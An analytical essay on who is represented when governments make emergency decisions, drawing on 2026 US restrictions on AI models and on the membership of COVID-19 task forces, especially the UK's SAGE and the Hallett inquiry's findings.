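# Whose interests are represented in emergency AI policymaking

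## Why emergencies narrow the group that decides

Governments make emergency AI policy when they believe that an artificial intelligence system poses a danger too pressing for ordinary lawmaking. They shorten or suspend their usual procedures and decide within hours to weeks, as they have done with lockdowns and bank rescues. In AI, emergency measures include orders to withdraw a model, limits on who may use one, demands that a developer disclose what it knows, and requests to pause a line of research. A few people usually make these decisions, and the choice of those people affects whose losses are taken into account.

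The United States supplied several examples in 2026. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the government directed Anthropic, an AI developer, to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company took both offline the same day (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026) and complained that the directive did not specify a security concern. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". On 30 June, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the administration had lifted the limits after a review.

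Access limits can also result from pressure. On 26 June OpenAI, a rival developer, confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small number of organisations vetted by the federal government, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reported that, in its request to pause, the administration had asked AI companies to stop work on mathematics that might help break encryption, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, disputed the general picture, saying in a statement that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026).

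When the European Commission seeks information from a developer under the EU's AI Act, it must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, according to its *Article 91* summary. The Commission's *Article 93* text also lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* described American practice as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. When a company complies with an informal request, it has no order to appeal, and outsiders have no document to read. Formal powers do not always help outsiders either, because the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions, with narrow exceptions, from the general rules that make agencies publish proposals and take comments, and from the general provisions for judicial review.

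COVID-19 is the obvious comparison, because governments everywhere took emergency measures against the same danger at about the same time and left a long record. Chatham House, a London policy institute, makes this comparison in its work on preparing for an AI crisis, noting that threats on computer networks, like infections, spread easily across borders. It warns that many governments responded slowly to the pandemic and neglected their most vulnerable people. However, pandemic restrictions applied directly to whole populations, while the American AI measures of 2026 applied to a few companies and affected everyone else through them. The virus was also already killing people, whereas the AI measures were mostly meant to prevent harms that had not yet happened. COVID-19 is therefore a better guide to how governments choose whom to listen to than to whether any particular AI restriction was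 justified.

### Presence and interests

An advisory body gives evidence or opinions to a decision-making body, which has the authority to adopt a measure. In the United Kingdom, for instance, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised and ministers decided. This formal division is less firm in practice. Chatham House notes that a crisis can allow technical experts, as well as officials, to "define the options for response", and whoever defines the options has considerable power over the choice.

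A group can have a seat in either kind of body without having its interests served. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave this distinction its standard form in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that, in her scheme, descriptive representation is the extent to which representatives resemble the people they stand for, in appearance, interests or experience. Substantive representation is what representatives do on those people's behalf, so a group can have it when none of its members are present, or lack it when some are. The philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the example of a Latino representative who inadvertently speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones.

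Pitkin thought people should choose representatives for what they do, not what they look like. Mansbridge (1999) argued in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* that having representatives from a group improves how well its interests are represented when the group mistrusts those in charge and when its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning not yet fully worked out. Emergencies easily produce the second condition. A week into a new danger, few people know how a restriction will affect them, and an official who works from a list of known interests will miss those that haven't yet been identified.

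A citizens' assembly is a group of residents who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. They are chosen by a lottery that balances characteristics such as age and region. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes this lottery as having two stages. A very large number of randomly selected people receive invitations, and a second draw among those who volunteer produces a group broadly representative of the public.

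### How the circle shrinks

The most obvious reason so few people take part is lack of time. When a directive arrives on a Friday afternoon and takes effect that evening, there is no time to convene a group. No stage of a citizens' assembly would fit into that afternoon. In the OECD's outline, members learn about the issue, deliberate and draft recommendations, and the public authority then responds to each recommendation with its reasons.

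Pressure may also change how the people already involved in a decision behave. *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) started from earlier research suggesting that organisations under stress move decisions up the hierarchy. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* describes an experiment with 40 teams of three, each made up of a leader, an expert and a member without power. Participants were more likely to name the expert as the most influential person if the expert was competent, and the leader if not. A three-person experimental team is very different from a cabinet, but the result suggests that expertise can offset rank in a crisis. That is somewhat reassuring for those who fear domineering leaders, but not for people who have neither expertise nor rank.

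Secrecy can shut people out even when there is plenty of time. VandeHei writes that the talks about encryption had been going on since the summer and stayed secret for months. Officials feared that China might steal the work. But people cannot object to a decision they do not know is pending, and meetings limited to people with security clearances draw on a narrow set of careers. Reuters reported, in the article that The Straits Times carried, that possible new rules included a clearance requirement for sensitive AI-driven cryptography research. Sometimes the procedure itself is secret. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished a framework for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. The philosopher Wendy Salkin,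 whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that an outsider to a group may properly speak for it in a forum that excludes its members. People shut out of a closed meeting can therefore still be represented if someone inside chooses to speak for them.

Officials in a hurry also call people they already know, and often this works. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. British authorities and private companies shared information partly through informal connections, which Chatham House thinks may have made the response faster. But central advice did not reach some National Health Service trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals, early enough, and they shut down their own systems as a precaution. Recruiting through contacts also favours people who resemble those already in the group. Inviting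 anyone to take part does not easily solve this, because the OECD finds that both open and closed calls for participants attract people with the most interest or stake in an issue and produce groups that do not mirror the population.

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that small groups organise to defend a shared interest more easily than large ones. In a large group, each member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, and each member benefits from any success whether or not they contributed. A rational, self-interested person therefore leaves the work to others, even when the whole group agrees on the goal. Large groups generally need to compel members to contribute or offer a separate reward that goes only to contributors.

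Suppose a rule costs five companies $100 million each and ten million users $50 each, so that each group loses $500 million in total. A lobbying campaign costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of getting the rule dropped, so its expected value is $10 million to each company and $5 to each user. Any one company would therefore pay for the campaign alone, but no user would. An emergency increases the companies' advantage because they have staff who can reply the same day, while the users would first have to find one another.

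Olson's list of "forgotten groups" included consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm labourers, who had urgent common interests and no lobby. He acknowledged that voting takes so little effort that many people do it, which gives scattered groups some influence at elections. That helps them less in an emergency, because the decision comes between elections and those affected may have no vote, like the foreign nationals whom the June directive shut out of Anthropic's models.

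### The argument for a small group

A narrow group may still decide well. The argument for one has four premises: people die when decisions are delayed; large groups decide slowly; few people have the relevant knowledge, so most of those left out could not have improved the decision; and elected leaders already represent everyone, so a small group acting under their authority leaves nobody unrepresented. If all four are true, a few experts and elected leaders should make the decision quickly.

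The premise that delay is dangerous is hard to dismiss in an epidemic. If infections double every three days, waiting a week multiplies them about fivefold. But haste can also kill. Kak recalls in *Lessons From a Pandemic* that India imposed its national lockdown in March 2020 with barely four hours' notice. When the government was later asked how many labourers had died or been injured while travelling home, it said it had no such data. Without counting the deaths caused by acting, a government cannot compare them with the deaths caused by waiting. Urgency also fades, which leaves time for consultation. Nobody could have consulted Anthropic's users on the evening of 12 June, but the restrictions lasted more than two weeks, long enough to ask some of them how the loss was affecting them. In the encryption talks, there were months in which to consult people.

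Large groups are generally slower to decide. Six people form 15 pairs and sixty form 1,770, and any pair can misunderstand each other. Chatham House credits the speed of the response to the 2007–08 financial crisis partly to concentrated authority that bypassed the usual veto points. But a group can become broader without becoming larger. A committee of ten epidemiologists could, for example, replace two of them with a head teacher and a labour inspector. Briefing newcomers takes time, so a government has to find them before the crisis. Chatham House also observes that responses fragment or stall where people contest the authority of those in charge, so a quick decision does not always bring a quick result.

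The need for rare expertise is a stronger reason to narrow the group in AI than in most fields. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the top models for dangerous abilities. But expertise in judging whether a danger is real does not carry over to judging whether a remedy is tolerable. A cryptographer can judge a weakness in a cipher, but clinics and small firms know which of them would be in trouble if a model suddenly became unavailable. The political theorist Anne Phillips's argument from "overlooked interests" makes the general point that people who have experienced exclusion can notice what is missing from a debate. AI poses a further difficulty because many of the people who understand a new model best work for the company selling it.

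The argument depends mostly on the premise about elected leaders, since without it the other three would justify government by specialists. That premise is strong because voters chose these leaders and can remove them, while nobody elected the charity director or union official whom a minister might invite instead. Pitkin complained that descriptive representation left no room for accountability. But a mandate to decide does not show that a leader has considered everyone's interests. Voters can punish leaders only for what they find out about, and only afterwards. Children, migrant workers and people in other countries cannot vote them out at all. Chatham House notes that after the financial crisis, poorer countries had little influence over the new rules written in response, although the crisis had hit them too.

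Together, the premises reasonably support having a small group make decisions in the first hours. They give much less support for limiting advice to a small group, and hardly any for keeping the same members months later.

Records should show how far a government went beyond that minimum, and three questions help establish it. The first is who took part, including each person's name and occupation and whether they advised or decided. The second is whose losses were considered. Membership lists cannot settle this, because a minister may count the losses of people who are absent and ignore those of people in the room. Minutes and written estimates of a measure's effects are better evidence. The third is who went unheard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "something that is left out" among the components of political representation on almost any account, so there will almost always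 be someone. Cases differ in how much those people stood to lose and whether anyone could have reached them in time.

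## Who sat on COVID-19 task forces around the world

Most governments set up task forces to run or advise on their national response to COVID-19. Several groups of researchers collected the membership lists and counted who was on them. These counts are the broadest evidence available on who took part in emergency decisions.

### Professions

In *Governance of the Covid-19 response*, Rajan, Koch and colleagues (2020) examined task forces in 24 countries during the first spring of the pandemic. They chose countries from different regions and income levels, and looked mainly for bodies that advised national leaders on the response as a whole. At least two of the researchers independently classified each task force member by current job, so a doctor who worked in public health counted as a public health specialist, not a clinician.

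Rajan and colleagues' table lists 116 infectious disease specialists, 40 of them on three British committees, and 30 epidemiologists. It lists three representatives of civil society organisations, one in Haiti and two in Portugal. Of the 15 economists, 13 belonged to a single technology task force in Italy with 74 members. Haiti had the only mental health specialist, though Guinea and the UK each had a psychologist. Rajan and colleagues also noted that there were no social workers, child development specialists or human rights lawyers. In their view, governments took "evidence" to mean academic research and overlooked what people living under the restrictions already knew.

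The missing professions were mostly those that deal with the side effects of a lockdown, such as domestic violence and worsening mental illness.

Some countries, including China, Kenya, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, had task forces made up entirely of government officials. These tended to cover more areas outside health, because ministries such as education and the interior had seats. Minutes were rarely available, so it is impossible to tell whether education officials ever raised the interests of children.

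Later interviews support much of this picture. *Participation of civil society organizations and academia in COVID-19 governance* (Asthana, Lin and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 64 people in Bangladesh, Jordan, Nigeria, Singapore, South Africa and the UK. Governments there were more likely to consult epidemiologists, modellers and infectious disease specialists than economists, sociologists or ethicists. Charities and community groups did a lot of the practical work, at first mostly on their own. When governments involved them, it was usually to spread information or help deliver things like vaccines. One Nigerian participant joined the official response because their organisation already sat on a state committee, which fits the pattern of hurried officials calling people they know. Civil society was also thinly represented in the interviews, with only 14 of the 64 participants,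 none of them from Bangladesh, South Africa or the UK.

### Women's share of the seats

Researchers have counted task force members by sex more thoroughly than by any other trait. For *Symptoms of a broken system*, van Daalen, Bajnoczki and colleagues searched in 2020 for the task forces of all 193 UN member states, using crowdsourcing, public documents and requests to governments and World Health Organization offices. By June they had complete membership information for 115 bodies in 87 countries. Men were the majority on 85.2% of these bodies and women on 11.4%, while 3.5% had equal numbers of each.

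Men were the majority in 85% of the 115 bodies. This is a share of bodies, not of people, so Spain's scientific committee, with four men and three women, counts the same as Thailand's national committee, which had 28 men and no women. Women made up 24% of the 1,817 members across all the bodies, so men held about 76% of the seats.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, kept a larger count. Their fact sheet *Women remain absent* (November 2021) covers 431 task forces in 187 countries. Women made up 24% of members across the 262 task forces with membership data. Regional averages ranged from 12% in Central and Southern Asia to 33% in the group comprising Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Women led 18% of the task forces with known leaders, but only 10% of those dealing with the economy.

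The two figures of 24% confirm each other less than they seem to, because their sources overlap. UNDP and UN Women's *COVID-19 Global Gender Response Tracker* (2021), the database behind the fact sheet, includes checked and updated data from both earlier studies, according to its methodological note.

Women held a larger share of seats on expert task forces (35%) than on decision-making ones (25%). The overall figure of 24% is lower than both, so it cannot be their average. UNDP and UN Women probably calculated it differently, perhaps by averaging within countries first. They classed any task force with a government member as decision-making, so a committee of twenty scientists and one minister would qualify even if it only gave advice. The gap therefore shows that women held a smaller share of seats on task forces that included government members, but not necessarily on those with more power.

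### What the missing lists hide

All these counts depend on information that governments made available. Van Daalen and colleagues could not find full membership details for 106 of the 193 states, and for 55 of those they found no task force. Germany was one of the 55, although Rajan and colleagues had already listed a German crisis unit drawn from six ministries. Other countries with no task force in the data may also have had one that the search missed.

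The UN data have no membership figures for 169 of the 431 task forces, but the missing figures are very unlikely to overturn the finding that men held most of the seats. If all the task forces were the same size, women would have had to hold about 90% of the seats on those 169 to bring their overall share up to half.

Finer comparisons are much less reliable. An earlier edition of UNDP and UN Women's *Women remain absent* listed Argentina among the countries with the highest representation of women, at 53%, based on two task forces. By November 2021 the data covered four, and the figure had dropped to 30%. Rajan and colleagues counted nine women among the 21 members of Britain's vaccination committee, while van Daalen and colleagues counted four among 20. Membership may have changed between the counts, but a difference that large suggests at least one of the lists was wrong or out of date.

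The bodies also differed widely in kind. Van Daalen and colleagues' 115 bodies include North Korea's Political Bureau, with 48 members, and a Finnish working group on work-related travel. UNDP and UN Women left out most bodies created before December 2019, which excluded standing groups such as Britain's SAGE. A country that relied on an existing committee could therefore appear to have hardly any advisers.

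There is also little research on how governments in poorer countries reached their decisions. *Governance and Public Health Decision-Making During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review of the empirical studies, found six large multi-country publications and 18 others. Of those 18, eleven dealt with high-income countries and one with a low-income country.

### Whether membership changed policy

Counting women on task forces measures their descriptive representation, not their substantive representation. UNDP and UN Women wrote that, given how few women took part, it was "not surprising" that only 64 of 226 countries and territories had a policy response covering women's economic security, unpaid care and violence against women. But these figures alone do not show that women's low participation caused the gaps in policy.

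Smith (2022), a political scientist, tested the link statistically in *Representation in times of crisis*. Smith used the UN tracker as it stood in March 2021 and kept only democracies that had not changed government since the pandemic began. That left 62 countries, five of them led by women. Smith expected an effect partly because of Mansbridge's argument about uncrystallised interests.

On average, women made up 21.8% of members on decision-making task forces and 36.3% on advisory ones. The share of women on decision-making task forces was 15.4 percentage points higher in countries led by a woman, after Smith adjusted for factors such as national wealth and existing gender inequality. The share of women in cabinet or parliament made no notable difference. Smith took this as a sign that women were scarce more because of who chose the members than because too few women were available. But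 the data included only five women leaders, so one or two unusual countries could account for much of the result.

For the policy test, Smith started from a dataset of 1,721 government measures, such as cash payments, wage subsidies and support for victims of domestic violence. UNDP and UN Women had coded 45% of them as gender-sensitive, meaning they addressed violence against women, unpaid care or women's economic security. Smith then estimated how a measure's probability of being gender-sensitive varied with the make-up of the country's task forces. A simple model used 1,182 measures, and a full model, which adjusted for more differences between countries, used 1,094.

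In the full model, a 10-percentage-point higher share of women was associated with a 3-point higher probability that a measure was gender-sensitive. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that raising women's share of seats from a quarter to a half would increase the proportion of gender-sensitive measures from 45% to about 52%. The estimate was statistically significant in the full model, but smaller and not significant in the simple model. It also lost significance when Smith analyzed advisory and decision-making bodies separately, possibly because the samples were smaller.

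The estimate for women leaders was larger, at 11.2 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 31, which is too wide a range to establish an effect or rule one out.

Even if the link between women's presence on task forces and gender-sensitive policy is real, the women on the task forces may not have influenced the policies. A government that cares about women's interests may appoint more women and also write more gender-sensitive policies, which it would have written even with an all-male task force. Smith adjusts for wealth, political system and the leader's ideology, which reduces this problem, but no dataset has a good measure of how much a cabinet cares about women's interests.

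Van Daalen and colleagues repeated a finding that countries with women in leadership suffered six times fewer COVID-19 deaths. Smith cites later researchers who judged the correlation spurious. The likely explanation is that women tend to lead wealthy democracies with capable states.

Governments can also choose task force members to suit an aim they have already settled on. Italy's minister for equal opportunities, for example, set up an all-women task force to propose ways of getting more women into work. Smith's data cannot show whether membership influenced policy or the reverse, because they give one set of membership figures per country for a whole year of measures, some of which may predate the task force.

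The way policies were coded raises further doubts. UNDP and UN Women classed every measure on violence against women as gender-sensitive by default, and also counted universal income payments to individuals. They judged how a measure was designed, not whether anyone carried it out. Longer hours for domestic violence services in Austria counted as one measure, as did a cash programme in Bangladesh worth about $350 million. A policy that harmed women received the same code as one that had nothing to do with them. Countries with greater gender inequality were more likely to adopt gender-sensitive measures. Smith suggests this is probably because more equal countries already had such policies, so a high score could mean that a government was catching up.

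Some of these errors, such as random mistakes in the membership lists, would tend to hide an effect, so the true link may be stronger than Smith found. The study gives modest support to the idea that having more women on task forces goes with more attention to women's needs, but no good reason to expect a large change from membership alone. Better evidence would have to come from inside the process. If minutes showed that an adviser raised a problem nobody else had noticed, and a later draft of the measure dealt with it, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than any correlation between countries.

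### The traits that nobody counted

None of the cross-country counts recorded members' income, disability or migration status. Only Rajan and colleagues recorded occupation, and only as professional specialism. Their categories distinguish a virologist from a lawyer but do not show whether any task force member had recently done a job that could not be done from home. Being able to work from home mattered a great deal in 2020, when many people felt, in a phrase Rajan and colleagues quote, that "self-isolation is a privilege for the rich".

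The gap exists largely because researchers can usually infer a committee member's sex from a pronoun, title or photograph on a government website, but can't look up whether that person grew up poor or has a chronic illness. Inequality between men and women is therefore the best measured, but a task force with equal numbers of men and women could still consist entirely of well-paid professionals.

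Van Daalen and colleagues acknowledged that sorting task force members into men and women left out anyone who was neither. Panama's government made a similar mistake in an emergency measure that allowed men and women out of their homes on different days. Transgender people faced harassment, fines and arrest when others decided that they had gone out on the wrong day.

A few governments recruited people with a wider range of experience. The United States set up a COVID-19 Health Equity Task Force whose members, according to the earlier edition of UNDP and UN Women's fact sheet, came from groups including immigrants, people with disabilities and Tribal governments. Its duties included advising on how to make the response fair and reach underserved communities. The separate White House Coronavirus Task Force consisted of 20 government and health ministry officials and three infectious disease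 specialists when Rajan and colleagues examined it in spring 2020.

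## How the United Kingdom chose its emergency scientists

Membership lists show who sat on a task force, but not who invited them or what happened to their advice. Much more of this is public for the United Kingdom, where a statutory inquiry questioned the scientists, officials and ministers involved. Its chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, published her report on the government's decision-making, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, in November 2025. Hallett (2025) judged that SAGE, the main channel for scientific advice, had worked well and did not need fundamental change. But SAGE's chairs had recruited people informally, and ministers had no comparable body for economic advice.

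### How SAGE works

SAGE has no standing members. COBR, the committee of ministers and officials that coordinates the response to major emergencies, activates it, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser usually chairs it. The adviser can also call a precautionary meeting before COBR has met. According to its *About us* page, SAGE has advised since 2009 on emergencies including volcanic ash, winter floods and a reservoir at risk of bursting.

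On 20 January 2020 Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, asked for SAGE to meet, as he told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) in a witness statement. It met two days later. Patrick Vallance, then the Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired that meeting and every later one, with Whitty as co-chair.

People attend SAGE as participants or observers. Participants are scientists from inside or outside government, and they debate. Observers come from departments and agencies. They may ask a question or clarify a point, but otherwise they listen and report back.

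SAGE's sub-groups did much of the detailed work. According to a May 2020 explainer (UK Government, 2020), the epidemic modelling group, SPI-M, had 40 to 45 participants and the behavioural science group, SPI-B, had 18. NERVTAG, a committee of 16 that already advised the health department on new respiratory viruses, stayed separate, but its chair attended SAGE. Other sub-groups covered subjects such as ethnicity, social care and the environment.

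After each meeting, a secretariat in the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) drafted minutes as a consensus statement. The co-chairs approved the minutes, and officials circulated them across government. Whitty described the aim as a "single integrated view" of the science, with an indication of how widely opinion varied. He and Vallance also briefed the prime minister and other ministers in person. Vallance (2023) explained in *Second Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance* that the prime minister and Cabinet then decided policy, while smaller groups of ministers met to keep up with events.

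SAGE's two chairs handled all its contact with decision-makers and passed very little information back. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, called them "scrupulous" about not repeating government discussions to SAGE. This protected the advice from political pressure but left the scientists to guess at the government's thinking. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SPI-B, could not tell which decisions its advice had affected. Edmunds also told Hallett that the modellers had been slow to examine lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because he was not sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. Scientists' guesses about politics therefore affected which options they developed in detail for ministers.

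Between January 2020 and February 2022, SAGE met 105 times, and more than 350 scientists contributed to its work. The UK Government's *List of participants of SAGE and related sub-groups* names people who gave expert input at even one meeting. Far fewer scientists attended any one meeting. The last, on 10 February 2022, had 30 scientists and 39 observers and officials, according to Research Professional News' *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies has not been activated since Covid*.

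### Who received an invitation

Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list of participants in consultation with the secretariat. They wanted people who knew about the questions SAGE had to answer, including some who had modelled epidemics in earlier emergencies such as Ebola. Hallett found that they had no systematic process for making the group diverse. Vallance acknowledged that there was a tendency to appoint experts who were already "known", and that this was a risk to diversity.

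The UK Government's *Enhanced SAGE Guidance*, in force before the pandemic, already called for "the most appropriate, rather than the most accessible experts". But Yardley said that SPI-B had neither the time nor the resources to search for them systematically in the early stages. The UK Government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024) keeps the old wording and adds that SAGE should be diverse. The UK Government (2024) says that this edition is not a substantive update and that a full review will follow once the relevant parts of the inquiry have ended.

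Leon Danon, a University of Bristol modeller who took part in the modelling group, said that epidemiologists from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated it, which he thought made its advice less robust than it could have been. Both institutions had world-leading teams, so a wider search would almost certainly have found them too, and the group compared their work with models from other universities, such as Warwick and Exeter. There is no way to test whether different modellers would have given more robust advice in spring 2020, but people who have worked together for years are more likely to share a mistaken assumption without noticing it.

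GO-Science (2024) defended the system as "sound and effective" and flexible enough to bring in the most relevant expertise. It ran the secretariat, so it was partly judging its own work, but Hallett also saw the flexibility as an advantage. Because membership was not fixed, the chairs could invite new people as the questions changed.

The scientists with the most influence were likely to be those whose employers and families could spare them. Yardley said that only people who could free up substantial time from their jobs and "home commitments" could contribute much to SPI-B. While schools were closed, this would have counted against scientists with young children. Most participants received no pay for this work. Universities got some money to cover their absence, but Catherine Noakes, who chaired the sub-group on the environment, said it was worth far less than the time they gave. Edmunds's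 team relied partly on a grant scheme that lasted at most 18 months, but the epidemic went on for more than two years.

The record could also omit the views of participants who disagreed with the majority. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, complained that SAGE and its sub-groups put too much emphasis on consensus, which left ministers with too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, replied that a prime minister who heard several scientific opinions would ask which one to believe, and would then rely on one person's view. That is a good reason for the chairs to give a central judgement, but not for the minutes to leave out serious disagreements. Hallett thought the consensus method was effective on balance, and recommended that future minutes state how confident the group is and explain the main uncertainties.

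### Late arrivals from the devolved governments

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own governments, which are responsible for health. SAGE is meant to serve all of them, but only Scotland had a representative at its first meeting. Wales's general chief scientific adviser was invited but did not go because health was outside his remit. Rob Orford, the Welsh adviser on health science, queried this on 5 February. He attended as an observer on 11 February and became a participant on 5 March. When a lawyer for bereaved Welsh families raised the delay, Whitty said he would include Wales much more quickly if he were in that position again (BBC, 2023).

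Northern Ireland was not invited to the first meeting. Its chief medical officer observed some meetings from February, but nobody summarised them for ministers there. The health department's chief scientific adviser, Ian Young, was on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March, which shows how a small government can lose much of its access to advice when one person falls ill. Northern Ireland had no group to interpret SAGE's work until Young set one up on 27 April, more than a month after the first lockdown began.

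Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, wanted advice better suited to Scotland and a chance for ministers to question the scientists directly, so her government set up its own Covid-19 Advisory Group. Its members came from existing networks and relationships. They included epidemiologists, virologists and behavioural scientists, but nobody who directly represented at-risk or vulnerable groups, and no specialists in health economics or ethics. The group also had trouble reaching the people it advised. Gregor Smith, who was Scotland's chief medical officer for most of 2020, attended 8 of its 40 meetings that year.

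### Economic advice without a SAGE

SAGE's role did not cover the economic consequences of the virus or of the measures against it. The UK government relied mainly on the Treasury, its finance ministry, for economic advice. From June 2020, the prime minister received economic briefings about every three or four weeks.

Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told Hallett that the Treasury had modelled the effects of particular decisions, such as how closing schools would affect parents' ability to work. But it had no estimate of how much a lockdown would reduce employment or economic activity, or of how much not having one would. The Treasury did not think it could work out what would have happened to the economy otherwise.

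The economic cost of a lockdown was difficult to estimate because many people would have avoided shops and offices without any order to do so if infections had kept rising. Comparing a locked-down economy with a normal one therefore exaggerates the cost. But epidemiologists also had to work without knowing how people would behave, and they modelled several scenarios rather than making a single prediction. The Treasury considered behaviour a key source of uncertainty, yet it did not use SPI-B.

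In September 2020 ministers considered a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. A briefing paper for the chancellor, who runs the Treasury, described it as "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly". The paper did not analyse the economic effects of going without a lockdown, so it could not show which option would do more economic damage. The following month Boris Johnson, then prime minister, wrote, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis".

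Some discussion of an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 went no further because people in government thought the Treasury already had the expertise. Hallett concluded that the Treasury's confidence in its own abilities had been misplaced, and the Treasury conceded that it should have used outside experts more. An economic SAGE would have faced the same uncertainty about what would have happened otherwise, but it could have challenged a paper that covered only one side of the decision. The 2024 guidance still leaves economic advice to the Treasury, working with other departments and outside experts.

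The devolved governments did not do much better. In April 2020 Scotland adopted a "four harms" framework, which considered economic and social damage alongside damage to health, and in July Wales set up a socio-economic sub-group. Northern Ireland had no formal structure for economic advice. Hallett found little evidence of substantive economic modelling in any of the four nations. Even a good estimate of total losses would not have shown ministers who was bearing them unless it was broken down by income, age and occupation.

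### What "following the science" concealed

Between 17 March and 17 April 2020, ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the UK government's 30 press conferences. During that month, nobody outside government could check the claim against SAGE's minutes. GO-Science published a first set of papers on 20 March and a second on 30 March, but participants' names came out only on 4 May and the minutes on 29 May. The delay followed established practice, as pre-pandemic guidance had advised that the best time to publish was often after the emergency.

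Scientific advice was only one influence on policy. Economic considerations weighed heavily in the decisions to ease restrictions in England in summer 2020. The government did not publish its economic advice, even after it began publishing SAGE's, so people who had lost work could not read the Treasury's advice about jobs. Angela McLean, who co-chaired the modelling group, said that the press conferences added to the misconception that science alone determined policy, because scientists stood beside ministers and nobody represented the other kinds of evidence.

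The phrase also suggested that scientists agreed with one another and that ministers had no real choice to make. Whitty thought the second suggestion could be misleading. Robin Swann, then Northern Ireland's health minister, saw no such problem, because politicians considered the advice and then made the decision. Ministers may well have worked that way, but the public could not see them doing it. Hallett concluded that the phrase had obscured ministers' responsibility for their own decisions and might have contributed to the abuse of scientists.

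This abuse is the best argument against full openness. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and Van-Tam's family received threats to cut their throats. Devi Sridhar, a member of the Scottish group, said she did not know whether she would serve again. Whitty thought that governments should normally publish scientific advice, but he worried that publishing names could deter good scientists from giving it. A government could partly address this by publishing the minutes at once and the names later, as happened with some of SAGE's early papers. The public would then have to wait to find out who had been left out.

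### Experts and representatives

Whitty opposed giving a seat on SAGE to "every possible representative group". He argued that it would have left those present less opportunity to challenge and debate the science, and feared that groups could become "impossibly large". In evidence covered by the BBC's *Between emergencies, you have to kind of elbow your way in*, he said that a separate mechanism should deal with economic and social costs. According to the BBC, the government did not set one up.

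Hallett accepted that advice has to come quickly and that groups must not grow too large, but replied that those present still needed a balance of disciplines, backgrounds and experiences. She wrote that experts from a wider range of backgrounds might have challenged orthodox thinking and known more about conditions on the ground. This only partly answers Whitty, because he objected to representatives and she mostly argued for a broader choice of experts.

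The gaps in the Scottish group illustrate the difference between expertise and representation. A health economist would have added knowledge the group lacked, but would have had no duty to argue for anyone in particular. A representative chosen by care home residents and their families would have had that duty, even if they knew nothing about epidemiology. A disabled epidemiologist could offer both scientific knowledge and personal experience, but she would not represent other disabled people unless they had chosen her. Similarly, SAGE's sub-group on ethnicity could study the risks that minorities faced without representing them.

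Better expertise can still help people who have no representative, because advisers may notice a harm that nobody else has raised. But knowing about a harm does not ensure that anyone will act on it. Vallance wrote that nobody should be surprised if the most disadvantaged suffer most in a future pandemic. Someone with a say in the decision has to argue for preventing the harm when doing so conflicts with other aims.

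Hallett's main proposal for recruitment was a register of experts from all four nations who would be willing to advise in an emergency. GO-Science would refresh it regularly through open calls, so that scientists outside the usual networks could put themselves forward before a crisis. In its March 2026 response, the UK Government (2026) said that GO-Science already kept a register and would refresh its selection processes during the year. It described open calls only as a "longer-term ambition", citing the possible number of applicants and the work of assessing them. Those concerns are reasonable, but without open calls the register could easily be limited to people officials already know.

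A register would not help experts who cannot afford to take part. Hallett recommended standard terms that include payment when advisory work takes people away from their jobs. The government promised to review its terms by 2027 and to produce guidance on when it might compensate universities, companies and other institutions for their employees' time.

It went further on devolved attendance. Hallett wanted the three governments to nominate a few representatives from the start of any emergency. Under the new guidance, their chief scientific advisers will be invited to observe from the outset, as will their chief medical officers in health emergencies. Inviting only the chief scientific advisers would have repeated the Welsh problem of January 2020. Advisers may also ask to send a deputy or bring additional officials, which could allow someone like Orford to attend.

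Hallett recommended that governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice as early as possible, with exceptions for reasons such as national security and personal safety. The UK government agreed that openness was important, but left it to "the government of the day" to weigh the risks of publishing. GO-Science will try to release SAGE's papers and minutes as soon as practicable. The government's response contains no similar commitment for the Treasury's analysis, so the public could again see the scientific case for a restriction without the economic one. The national security exception would also cover much of the advice in a dispute like the one over AI and encryption in 2026.

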